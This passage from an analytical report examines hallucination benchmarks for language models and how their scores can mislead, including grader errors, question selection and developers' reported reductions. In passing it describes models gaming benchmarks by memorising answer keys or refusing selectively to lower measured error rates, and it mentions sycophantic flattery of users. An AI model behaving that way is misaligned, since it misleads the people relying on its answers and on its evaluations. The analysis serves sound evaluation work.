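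Some of the reference answers are also faulty. Wei and colleagues had another person answer 1,000 of the questions, examined the disagreements, and estimated that about 3% of the questions had a real problem. One question had two correct answers because John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. A model that gave the year missing from the answer key would appear to hallucinate, even though its answer was correct.

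Errors at this rate hardly affect a comparison between models that score 40% and 50%, but they would matter near the top of the scale. A model that was always right would score about 97%, so a score of 99% would be a reason to suspect that a model had memorised the answer key, including its mistakes.

### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

Haas and colleagues at Google cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions and called the result SimpleQA Verified. At each step, they recorded the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The F-score combines a model's accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on those it attempts.

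| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI developers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Correct or remove questions whose sources conflict | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
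| Remove easy questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score barely changed, from 55.1 to 55.6, but only because two larger changes nearly cancelled out. Fixing the faulty questions and accepting near misses on numbers raised it from 54.0 to 58.4. Haas and colleagues then removed 73 questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered correctly, to leave developers more room for improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro probably answered most of these correctly too. If it answered all of them correctly, removing them would have lowered its score to about 55.4, close to the published 55.6.

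The change to numerical answers shows how much marking alone can affect a score, since the questions stayed the same. One question is how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference answer is 2,111,578, and a model that replied 2,111,532 got no credit under the old rule, which required every digit to match. The new rule accepts anything within about 5% for numbers this large. Changing the numerical answers this way added 1.9 points to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score.

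Google has an interest in the result because its model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, leads on the new test. But Gemini also led on the original test, and its lead over GPT-5 was smaller on the new one, at 3.3 points instead of 4.6. These figures don't suggest that Haas and colleagues chose the questions to help Gemini against GPT-5, its closest competitor.

### Selection by failure

When Haas and colleagues had to choose between similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. The original SimpleQA included a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. Selecting questions this way makes a benchmark difficult but puts the models used for selection at a disadvantage, as with the filtering of AA-Omniscience's questions.

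Part of the disadvantage comes from chance. Suppose a model always answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, never answers another 400 correctly, and gets each of the remaining 200 right half the time. The tester runs the model once and keeps the questions it gets wrong.

| Invented figures | Questions | Right in first run | Kept for the test | Right in second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
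| Right half the time | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Never right | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 50 |

On the 500 questions the tester kept, the model scored 0% in the first run and 10% in the second, although it hadn't changed. This is regression to the mean. Some of its failures in the first run were bad luck, so it got some of those questions right in the second.

The model's score is still far below the 50% it would get on all 1,000 questions. A second model that also knows half the answers, but whose gaps are unrelated to the first model's, would score about 50% on the same test. If the second model came out a year later, its developer could announce a 40-point improvement even though both models know half the answers. Real models tend to find the same questions hard, so the later model's advantage would be smaller, but it would still have one.

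Scores on the two versions of SimpleQA partly fit this pattern. The original scores below are calculated from the differences Haas and colleagues report.

| F-score | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 34.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.3 | 28.3 |
| o3 | 50.0 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5 | 50.5 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 55.6 |

GPT-4o, which helped select the questions, scored 3.5 points lower on the new version than on the old one. As a result, GPT-5 appears 17 points better than GPT-4o on the new version but only 12 points better on the old one. The gap between o3 and GPT-5, neither of which helped select the questions, stayed at about half a point.

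Selection may not explain the whole difference, because the new version also has a different mix of topics and answer types. Claude Opus 4 lost 4.0 points even though it was not used to select the questions, perhaps because it has many of the same gaps as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But Gemini 2.5 Pro gained slightly, even though an earlier Gemini model was used to select them.

Keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the share of faulty questions, because every model tends to fail when the answer key is wrong. Suppose 3% of questions have a wrong key, and a model fails all of these and half of the others. If the tester keeps only the questions the model failed, nearly 6% of them will have a wrong key. Testers therefore need to check the answers after selecting hard questions, as Haas and colleagues did. Artificial Analysis took on the same risks when it rebuilt AA-Omniscience and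 dropped the questions that had become too easy.

### Vectara's replacement leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, runs a leaderboard that, like TruthfulQA, became saturated. Models summarise articles, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that Vectara's own grading model flags as containing unsupported content. Bang and colleagues noted that by December 2024 many leading models had rates below 5%.

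Vectara replaced the articles and changed the prompt in November 2025.

| | Old leaderboard | New leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 1,000 | More than 7,700 |
| Material | News | Ten fields, including law, medicine and technology, with articles of up to 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words) |
| Examples of hallucination rates | GPT-4o 1.5%, Llama 3.1 405B 3.9%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.6% | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 3.3%, Gemini 3 Pro 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 above 10% |

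Rates rose sharply, and some of the most capable models ranked poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, came first, while Gemini 3 Pro, Google's newest flagship at the time, ranked outside the top 25.

The higher error rates on the new leaderboard don't prove that the low rates on the old one were an illusion, because a harder test gives higher rates even if all the earlier progress was real. About half of the new articles are complex, and one of Vectara's examples is a page from a chip manual about which pins control how a device starts up. Longer articles can also raise the error rate, because the prompt allows a summary to be up to a fifth as long as the article, and one unsupported claim is enough to fail it. If each sentence had a 1% chance of containing an error, 5% of five-sentence summaries would fail, compared with 18% of twenty-sentence ones.

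To learn whether the earlier gains were real, a tester would have to run both older and newer models on the new articles. In the invented example below, the newer model gets the same two scores whether or not its gain was real.

| Invented hallucination rates | Old articles | New articles |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model | 2% | 12% |
| Older model, if the gain was general | 8% | 30% |
| Older model, if the gain was limited to the old articles | 8% | 12% |

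Vectara re-tested many models but left out those it believed people no longer used widely, which are the ones needed for this comparison. Bean and colleagues recommend that anyone who revises a benchmark compare results on the old and new versions, as Haas and colleagues did for SimpleQA. In its announcement, Vectara says only that the new rates are much higher.

Refusals can also distort the ranking, because Vectara calculates the rate only from articles that a model agrees to summarise. Its top-25 list includes only models that summarised at least 95% of the articles. But a model that would hallucinate on 10% of all articles could meet that threshold and still nearly halve its rate by refusing half of the articles on which it would hallucinate.

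### Errors by the grader

A grader that is reliable on average can still be wrong about many of the hallucinations it reports. In the check of SimpleQA's reference answers, a person answered 1,000 questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. Wei and colleagues read all 56 and found that 15 were correct. The grader had marked fewer than 2% of the correct answers wrong, but these made up more than a quarter of the 56.

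This problem gets worse as models improve. Suppose that a model's true error rate is e, and that the grader wrongly flags a share f of good answers and misses a share m of bad ones. Then

measured error rate = f + (1 − f − m)e.

Suppose a grader marks 5% of correct answers as wrong and 5% of wrong answers as correct. If a model's true error rate falls from 50% to 25%, the measured rate falls from 50% to 27.5%, which is close to the truth. But if the true rate falls from 2% to 1%, the measured rate falls only from 6.8% to 5.9%, a drop of about 13% when the true rate has halved. A 5% error rate is realistic for automatic graders, since Bang and colleagues found that theirs judged correctness accurately about 96% of the time.

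Changing the grader can therefore make a model appear to improve. In the same example, the measured rate for a model with 2% true errors would fall from 6.8% to 3.9% if a new grader wrongly flagged 2% of good answers instead of 5%. That is a bigger drop than if the model had stopped making errors and the grader had stayed the same.

Vectara has changed its grader several times. It started a new leaderboard when it introduced one version, according to its *HHEM 2.1*. *hallucination-leaderboard*, a guide by the software vendor DEV.co, lists version 2.3 as the grader for the 7,700 articles. Scores from before and after November 2025 may therefore reflect different graders as well as different articles and prompts.

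A very low measured hallucination rate can't include many false alarms, but the grader may have missed many hallucinations. Bang and colleagues give Vectara's old rates as 1.5% for GPT-4o and 4.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports rates of 15.9% and 16.4% for versions of the same two models, using a different grader, a language model that sees human-marked examples before it judges a response. The tasks differ too, so the grader may not be the main reason for the higher rates. But GPT-4o's large advantage over Llama almost disappears, so it may have depended on how Vectara measured hallucination.

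Graders are also unreliable on answers that are neither plainly right nor plainly wrong. Haas and colleagues had SimpleQA's grader mark the same responses ten times, then read the responses whose marks varied most. Many of these contained extra information, approximate numbers or soft refusals. For example, one model was asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department. It replied that the show gives no exact figure, but that he had clearly been there a long time. The reference answer is seven. A grader could reasonably mark that reply as an abstention or as a false claim about the show, and only the second would count as a hallucination.

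Haas and colleagues rewrote the grading instructions to settle such cases. A response that lists several possible answers without choosing one now counts as an abstention.

### Equivalent prompts, different hallucinations

Small changes to the prompt can affect which answers a model gets wrong, even when the model, questions and grader stay the same. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) calls this prompt multiplicity. It tested 16 open models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, varying details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the order of the options.

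Llama 2 13B Chat's accuracy on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, stayed close to 35% across different prompts, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point. But its answer changed with the prompt on 61% of the questions. Accuracy stayed stable because about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy, but its answers changed on only 31% of the questions. In one question, a pregnant woman needs treatment after a test for Lyme disease. The model chose tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy, whatever the order of the options. The base version, which lacks the instruction training, gave different answers depending on the order.

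An ordinary score counts unstable errors and repeated errors alike as hallucinations, but they call for different remedies. Asking again can expose an unstable answer, but not an error that the model repeats every time. Kalai and colleagues' check, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree, also misses these repeated errors. Ganesh and colleagues found that four common methods of detecting hallucinations were better at separating stable answers from unstable ones than right answers from wrong ones.

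These results make individual examples of progress less convincing. A developer may show a question that its old model got wrong and its new one gets right, but the old model might have got it right if the options had been in another order. This problem affects average scores less, since they hardly changed between prompts in this study.

The 61% figure counts every question whose answer changed under at least one prompt, so trying more prompts can only raise it. It is not the chance that any one change of prompt will alter an answer. The models are also several years old, and newer ones may well be more stable. The test had the models choose between options, though Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that having them write their own answers is closer to how people use chatbots.

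### What short questions omit

Haas and colleagues report that models with access to search get nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified, so the test is of little use for judging products that search the web before answering. It also omits other tasks that people commonly give chatbots.

Wei and colleagues say it is an open question whether models that do well on short questions also make fewer errors in long answers. Bang and colleagues tested long answers by splitting each response into separate claims and checking them against Wikipedia. On average, 71% of GPT-4o's claims had support, the highest share among the 13 models. At that rate, a response with 30 claims would contain about nine without support.

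FaithEval, a benchmark in Bang and colleagues' suite, gives models documents that lack the answer, contradict one another or conflict with common knowledge. Models often answered from common knowledge when the document contradicted it, or answered confidently when the document didn't contain the answer. Vectara's test also uses documents, but its only task is summarising one article at a time.

Neither SimpleQA nor Vectara's test includes conversations like those in HalluHard.

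SimpleQA also leaves out questions with false premises, because its writers made sure that every question had an answer. A model therefore never earns a point on SimpleQA for doubting that something exists. That doubt is the right response to questions that Bang and colleagues asked about invented things, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse and animals whose names were mixed from real ones. GPT-4o treated 66% of the mixed names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines as real, compared with 11% for Llama 3.1 405B.

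## Whether gains on one benchmark appear on others

A model that has become more truthful in general should do better on many hallucination tests, including ones its developer did not target. If the developer trained it for one test, most of the improvement should appear on that test. Outsiders can therefore look for benchmaxxing by comparing a model's gains across benchmarks, even without knowing its training data.

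Different tests measure different abilities. A model can learn more facts without getting better at summarising documents, so a gain that appears on SimpleQA but not on Vectara's leaderboard could be real. Disagreement between two tests is a stronger reason to doubt a gain when both measure the same ability in much the same way.

### GLM-5.2 on AA-Omniscience and HalluHard

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, appears reliable on one test but not on another. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 28.1% on AA-Omniscience. In a blog post from the same month, *Bigger models are not the way*, Shrimpton (2026) lists rates of 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. He concludes that GPT-5.5 hallucinates three times as much as GLM-5.2.

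On HalluHard, the test of long conversations with citations, GLM-5.2's reported hallucination rate without web search is 74.8%, compared with 46.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking. Fan and colleagues tested neither model in their paper, so these two figures are less well documented than the paper's own. But the paper contains a similar case in Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience when that test launched (26%) and the third-highest on HalluHard (79.5%).

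Much of the contradiction comes from how the two benchmarks define the hallucination rate. A model lowers its rate on AA-Omniscience whenever it abstains instead of answering wrongly. HalluHard's rate is the share of checked claims that are hallucinated, so making fewer claims lowers it only if the remaining claims are more accurate on average.

The closest equivalent on AA-Omniscience is the share of a model's answers that are wrong, leaving out abstentions and partial answers. GLM-5.2 answered 25% of the questions correctly and about 21% wrongly, and abstained on most of the rest, so 46% of its answers were wrong. GPT-5.5 answered 57% correctly and about 37% wrongly, so 39% of its answers were wrong. By this measure GPT-5.5 hallucinated less than GLM-5.2, although Shrimpton used the same test to argue the opposite.

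The table shows six models with results on both tests. The third column of figures is calculated.

| | AA-Omniscience: accuracy | AA-Omniscience: H | AA-Omniscience: wrong, of answers given | HalluHard, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 58% | 79.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 25% | 28% | 46% | 74.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 32% | 47% | 50% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 38% | 61% | 50% | 53.8% |
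| GPT-5 | 41% | 82% | 54% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 91% | 42% | 61.9% |

Across these models, H and the HalluHard rate have a correlation of about −0.7, so models that do better on one test tend to do worse on the other. Replacing H with the share of answers that are wrong changes the correlation to about +0.4. Six models are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the reasoning settings don't all match, but the change of sign shows how much the correlation depends on the denominator.

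Accuracy on AA-Omniscience also correlates with the HalluHard hallucination rate at about −0.7, so models with more knowledge tended to hallucinate less on HalluHard. That makes sense because HalluHard asks models to cite sources from memory. Models also abstain much less in long answers, so a habit of declining short questions doesn't help them much there.

#### Was GLM tuned for the test?

The definitions don't explain why GLM improved much more on AA-Omniscience than on HalluHard between releases. The press article *z.ai's open source GLM-5 achieves record low hallucination rate* (2026) reports that GLM-5 had a net score of −1 on AA-Omniscience in February 2026, 35 points above its predecessor, GLM-4.7. GLM-5.2 later scored 4. GLM-4.7 must have answered at least 36% of the questions wrongly to score −36. GLM-5.2 answered 21% wrongly, at least 15 percentage points less. On HalluHard, the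 hallucination rate fell only from 77.1% for GLM-4.7 to 74.8% for GLM-5.2, which could be chance.

Many people suspect that the developers of some open-weight models tune them for benchmark scores. A 35-point jump in one release, three months after AA-Omniscience came out, is consistent with that. But Z.ai could also have produced that jump by training the model to decline short factual questions because it thought this would help users. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this kind of training removed many errors on unfamiliar short questions but far fewer on other kinds of task.

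Whether a model's weights are public does little to explain why the two tests disagree, since they also disagree on Claude 4.5 Haiku, whose weights are private. DeepSeek V4 Pro has public weights, but its developer is unlikely to have accepted a rate of 94% if it had been tuning for this measure.

Shrimpton also gave DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 a Python task that was impossible as stated. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote code for it anyway, while GLM-5.2 pointed out the problem. A single prompt is only weak evidence that GLM-5.2's caution extends beyond quiz questions. A better check would be to run GLM-4.7 and GLM-5.2 on a different set of short factual questions, with no instruction about wrong answers. If wrong answers fell about as much as they did on AA-Omniscience, tuning for that benchmark would be a poor explanation for the drop.

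### How model ranks differ within FACTS

Google's FACTS suite makes comparison easier because it runs the same 15 models through four tests, which are the parametric and grounding tests, a search test and a multimodal test. In the search test, models use the same search engine to answer questions that usually take several steps. For example, they are given a drug's database number and must find the month in 2017 when European regulators granted it orphan status. In the multimodal test, models answer questions about images, and a response counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts none of them. One response failed because it gave the wrong year for a locomotive's introduction, even though it identified the locomotive correctly.

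Cheng and colleagues average the four accuracy scores into a single FACTS Score, but many models rank very differently on the separate tests.

| Rank among 15 models | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Grok 4 | 10 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 14 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 5 | 14 | 7 |

The correlations between pairs of tests, calculated from the published scores, range from 0.08 (multimodal and search) to 0.53 (multimodal and parametric) and average 0.34. With only 15 models, a correlation of 0.34 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.7.

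Some of the differences in rank probably come from how Google built the tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash is last on search, but Cheng and colleagues had removed every search question that this model could answer without searching. It ranks second on grounding, where the two judges are Gemini 2.5 Flash itself and GPT-5, which ranks third. Cheng and colleagues used two judges to limit any tendency of a model to favour its own writing, but if each judge favours itself, averaging their scores would still raise both models' results.

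Higher accuracy also doesn't always mean fewer hallucinations. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy on the multimodal test, 46.9%, because its responses tended to include more of the essential facts. But only 58.8% of its responses were free of contradictions, compared with 65.1% for GPT-5 mini, which would rank first if only false statements counted.

### Differences between models and changes between releases

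The correlations above compare different models at one time, so they can't show whether a gain on one test carries over to another. This invented example illustrates why.

| Invented scores | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, old release | 30 | 20 |
| Small model, new release | 40 | 20 |
| Large model, old release | 60 | 50 |
| Large model, new release | 70 | 50 |

Scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.95 across the four models because the large model does better on both. A developer could cite that correlation as evidence that test A measures something general, even though both new releases gained 10 points on test A and none on test B.

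The correlation between score changes from one release to the next is more relevant. FACTS includes six pairs of models that are nearly successive releases.

| Change in accuracy, in points | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 to GPT-5 | +33.4 | +4.2 | −1.3 | +2.9 |
| o4-mini to GPT-5 mini | +29.0 | +7.0 | −4.5 | +1.7 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | −19.6 | −2.3 | −12.6 | −15.3 |
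| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3 Pro | −5.2 | −0.8 | +13.2 | +19.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet to 4.5 Sonnet | +5.7 | +2.5 | +8.6 | +8.2 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus to 4.5 Opus | +7.3 | +6.1 | −2.6 | +8.2 |

The changes have an average correlation of 0.35, almost the same as the average for the scores themselves. But that average depends heavily on GPT-5.1, the only release that got worse on everything, and drops to −0.33 without it. Six releases are too few to tell whether gains on one kind of factuality test generally come with gains on others.

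Score changes on the parametric and search tests, which both require short factual answers, have a correlation of 0.91, or 0.85 without GPT-5.1. Changes on the grounding and multimodal tests, which both supply material for the model to work from, have a correlation of 0.83, or 0.68 without GPT-5.1. These correlations would be consistent with developers improving one ability at a time, but the sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

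#### Gemini 3 Pro

Google's upgrade from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro has been measured on more tests than most model upgrades. The SimpleQA Verified figures come from Google DeepMind (2025).

| Accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | 39% | 56% |
| SimpleQA Verified | 54.5% | 72.1% |
| FACTS parametric | 63.2% | 76.4% |
| FACTS search | 63.9% | 83.8% |
| FACTS multimodal | 46.9% | 46.1% |
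| FACTS grounding | 74.2% | 69.0% |

Accuracy rose by 13 to 18 points on all three tests of recalling short facts. This is strong evidence that the model had more knowledge to draw on. Google built two of the tests, but Artificial Analysis built the third, AA-Omniscience, and launched it in November 2025, the same month that Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Google is very unlikely to have trained the model for that test, because it didn't exist yet. Training on similar short factual questions could still have contributed to the gains, since SimpleQA had been public for a year.

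Although the model knew more, its grounding score, which measures faithfulness to documents, fell by 5.2 points, more than the margin of error of about 3 points. Gemini 3 Pro also ranked outside the top 25 on Vectara's new summarisation leaderboard. A company that wanted a model to summarise contracts would have learned little from the large gains at the top of the table.

Google DeepMind says the error rate fell by 55% on search and 35% on the parametric test. These figures count every response that wasn't correct as an error, including abstentions. On search, the share of responses that were neither correct nor abstentions roughly halved, from 23.5% to 11.8%. That is still a large improvement, but part of the 55% drop came from fewer abstentions.

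#### GPT-5 and GPT-5.1

From o3 to GPT-5, OpenAI's scores changed in almost the opposite way to Google's. Accuracy on the grounding test nearly doubled, from 36.2% to 69.6%, while accuracy on the parametric test fell slightly. The F-score on SimpleQA, which measures much the same ability as the parametric test, rose by only half a point.

GPT-5's role as a grounding judge can't explain the whole gain. The final score is the average of the two judges' scores, so if the score from Gemini 2.5 Flash had not risen, the score from GPT-5 would have had to rise by 67 points. The smaller GPT-5 mini gained nearly as much over o4-mini.

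GPT-5.1 gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 on one test of short factual recall but more on another. On AA-Omniscience, wrong answers fell from 49% of questions for GPT-5 to 32% for GPT-5.1. On the FACTS parametric test, abstentions fell from 13.3% to 11.3% and accuracy fell by 12.6 percentage points. The remaining responses, which are nearly all wrong answers, rose from 31% to about 45%.

Training towards AA-Omniscience can't be the reason, because Artificial Analysis included GPT-5.1 in the results it published when it launched the test. A difference in settings is more likely. The AA-Omniscience figures are for both models at high reasoning effort, but Cheng and colleagues don't say what effort they used. GPT-5.1 also did much worse than GPT-5 on grounding and search, as one might expect if it had reasoned less.

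GPT-5.1 may also have become better at following AA-Omniscience's instruction to abstain when unsure, without becoming more cautious by default. Running both models on both sets of questions at the same reasoning effort, with and without the instruction, would show which explanation is right.

### General capability as a common cause

Scores on different hallucination benchmarks can also rise together because newer models are better at most tasks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined models' results on standard capability tests into one score and compared it with the same models' results on safety tests. Scores on several safety tests, including TruthfulQA, correlated strongly with the capability score. *Safetywashing* warns that developers could present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety.

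A close relationship with general capability makes a hallucination score less informative, but not wrong, because a gain that comes from capability can still help users. If someone already knows that a new model is more capable, a test that only tracks capability adds little to what they know about its truthfulness.

AA-Omniscience was less open to this objection at its launch. Jackson and colleagues compared its net score with Artificial Analysis' overall intelligence index and found that models with high index scores didn't reliably have high net scores. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but poorly on AA-Omniscience because they often guessed, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did better on AA-Omniscience than expected from its general ability. The index then combined ten other tests, but recent versions include AA-Omniscience itself, so some agreement between the two scores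 is now guaranteed by how the index is calculated.

GLM-5.2 also improved much more on other benchmarks than on AA-Omniscience. It has the same number of parameters as GLM-5.1 but scored 11 points higher on the overall index and 12 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Its accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose only from 24.2% to 25.1%, and its hallucination rate fell by just over a point. The model had evidently become much better at solving problems without learning many more of the facts this test covers.

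Newer and more capable models may do no better on a test that doesn't depend on real-world knowledge. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' statements against a defined artificial world, which is a grid in one part of the test. On the 12 hardest combinations of level and text format, the older o3 had an average hallucination rate of 15.5%, compared with 17.1% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 did better than o3 on five of the combinations, worse on five and the same on two.

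This subset includes only combinations on which at least five models had hallucination rates of 20% or more, so it could leave out easier levels where GPT-5.5 improved. But it is a useful contrast with AA-Omniscience, where OpenAI's progress from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 came entirely from greater knowledge, which doesn't help a model keep track of a grid.

### What several tests can show together

Averaging several tests gives a better measure of whatever they have in common. Suppose every test score, put on a standard scale, has two parts: a common factor g, which all the tests share, and a part u that is specific to the test. If any two tests have a correlation of ρ, then

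score = √ρ × g + √(1 − ρ) × u.

A single test therefore has a correlation of √ρ with the common factor. When k tests are averaged, their specific parts partly cancel out, and the correlation becomes

√[kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)].

With an average correlation between tests of 0.4, this gives the following results.

| Number of tests | Correlation of their average with the common factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 |
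| 2 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

Most of the benefit of averaging tests comes from the first few. If the correlation between each pair of tests is 0.34, the FACTS average, one test has a correlation of 0.58 with the common factor and the average of four has a correlation of 0.82. These figures are only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that every pair of tests is equally correlated, and the FACTS correlations vary widely.

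Averaging several tests also limits how much a developer can raise the overall score by training towards one of them. If this adds 20 points on one of five tests and nothing on the others, the average rises by only four. The separate scores are worth publishing as well as the average, because readers can then see that only one has risen.

The calculation does not identify the common factor, which could be truthfulness, general capability or skill at taking tests, such as the skill gained from the multiple-choice practice that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied. A developer that trains a model on many short factual questions could raise its scores on SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience and the FACTS parametric test together. The average of those scores would then be a precise measure of something that users may not notice, and adding a fourth test of the same kind would only make it more precise.

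## Evidence from real use and professional work

The most direct evidence of whether users benefit from better models comes from the questions they ask and the work they do with the answers. Developers hold nearly all of this data, though outsiders can approximate it by asking the products typical questions. Developers' data and outside tests both suggest that assistants have become more accurate, but outsiders can't check the developers' figures and have seldom repeated their own tests.

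### GPT-5 on ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The models could search the web, as they can by default in ChatGPT. A separate language model, also with web access, extracted factual claims from each response and checked them for errors. The card doesn't include the prompts or the number used, so outsiders can't rerun the test.

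The first three rows below come from OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, published with the card. The last row is calculated from them. GPT-5 thinking replaced o3, and GPT-5 main, a faster model, replaced GPT-4o.

| | o3 | GPT-5 thinking | GPT-4o | GPT-5 main |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 12.7% | 4.5% | 12.9% | 9.6% |
| Responses with at least one major error | 22.0% | 4.8% | 20.6% | 11.6% |
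| Correct claims per response | 7.7 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 5.9 |
| Wrong claims per response | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The reasoning model improved a great deal, making about 0.8 fewer wrong claims and 0.5 fewer correct ones per response than o3. The faster model's gain is less clear, because it made 0.4 fewer wrong claims and 0.9 fewer correct ones. Its responses contained about 16% fewer claims in total, which explains part of the drop in responses with a major error.

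The improvement from o3 to GPT-5 thinking was much smaller on SimpleQA than on users' questions. Without search, GPT-5 thinking answered 40% of SimpleQA questions wrongly, compared with 46% for o3. Training aimed at SimpleQA would have produced the opposite pattern.

Search doesn't seem to explain the difference. OpenAI also tested long answers to prompts from two public benchmarks, LongFact and FActScore. GPT-5 thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with or without search. o3 graded the answers, so any bias toward its own writing would have hurt GPT-5's score. GPT-5 was also nearly twice as accurate as o3 on Google's grounding test, which OpenAI did not run.

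The grader in the traffic test is harder to assess. When people checked the claims independently, they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. A 25% disagreement rate is large compared with a 4.5% error rate, so the checked claims probably included a higher share of doubtful ones than ordinary responses do. But random false alarms would tend to make a relative improvement look smaller, and they could not easily create a 65% fall in the error rate unless the grader treated the two models differently.

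OpenAI may also have trained GPT-5 against a measure like this one. To reduce sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, it scored the model's responses to conversations resembling ChatGPT traffic and used the scores as a reward in training. The card lists hallucination as another focus of training but doesn't describe the method. If OpenAI used its factuality grader in the same way, GPT-5's training also prepared it for the traffic test, though with material much closer to ordinary use than quiz questions are.

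OpenAI also compared the models' sycophancy in live use. The new fast model's sycophancy score on prepared prompts was 64% lower than GPT-4o's, and in early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The system card includes no live comparison for hallucination.

As with PersonQA, OpenAI's figures differ from card to card. According to the online outlet AIgazine's summary of the later GPT-5.2 card, about 1.1% of GPT-5 thinking's claims were incorrect, and 7.3% of its responses contained a major error. The share of incorrect claims is a quarter of the figure OpenAI gave in August 2025, while the share of responses with a major error is about 50% higher. OpenAI must have changed the prompts, the grader or the model.

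In that later card, GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5, with 1.5% of its claims incorrect, and GPT-5.2 did better than both, with 0.8% incorrect. Independent tests had similar results. GPT-5.1 scored lower than GPT-5 on all four FACTS tests, and GPT-5.2 did better on HalluHard.

### The 52.5% claim and later system cards

In May 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with GPT-5.5 Instant. The announcement, *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026), reports that the new model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

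OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes three sets of prompts chosen to show where models are most likely to hallucinate: conversations heavy in factual claims, conversations that users of earlier models had flagged, and difficult high-stakes prompts. These are not a sample of ordinary use, and OpenAI warns that the results do not reflect how often errors occur in ChatGPT. A language model with web access again graded the responses. The card's text gives no sample size and doesn't mention whether the tested models could search.

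OpenAI calls the fact-heavy conversations its primary set, but its announcement gives no percentage for them. It leads with the high-stakes prompts, where the card reports especially large gains. The announcement also gives only relative reductions. A 52.5% reduction could mean that inaccurate claims fell from 20% of all claims to 9.5%, or from 2% to about 1%, and the difference would matter a lot to someone asking about a drug dose.

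The flagged conversations favour newer models, as SimpleQA Verified does, because OpenAI chose conversations in which its earlier models had made errors. This selection can't explain the larger gain on high-stakes prompts unless OpenAI also chose those prompts because earlier models had failed on them. OpenAI doesn't say in the card how it judged the prompts' difficulty.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card from August, uses the same three categories and repeats the warning. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of factual errors was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's in all three. The rate for GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, was over 60% lower on high-stakes prompts but only about 30% lower on the other two sets. The improvement reported for Luna could therefore double depending on which set OpenAI chose to quote.

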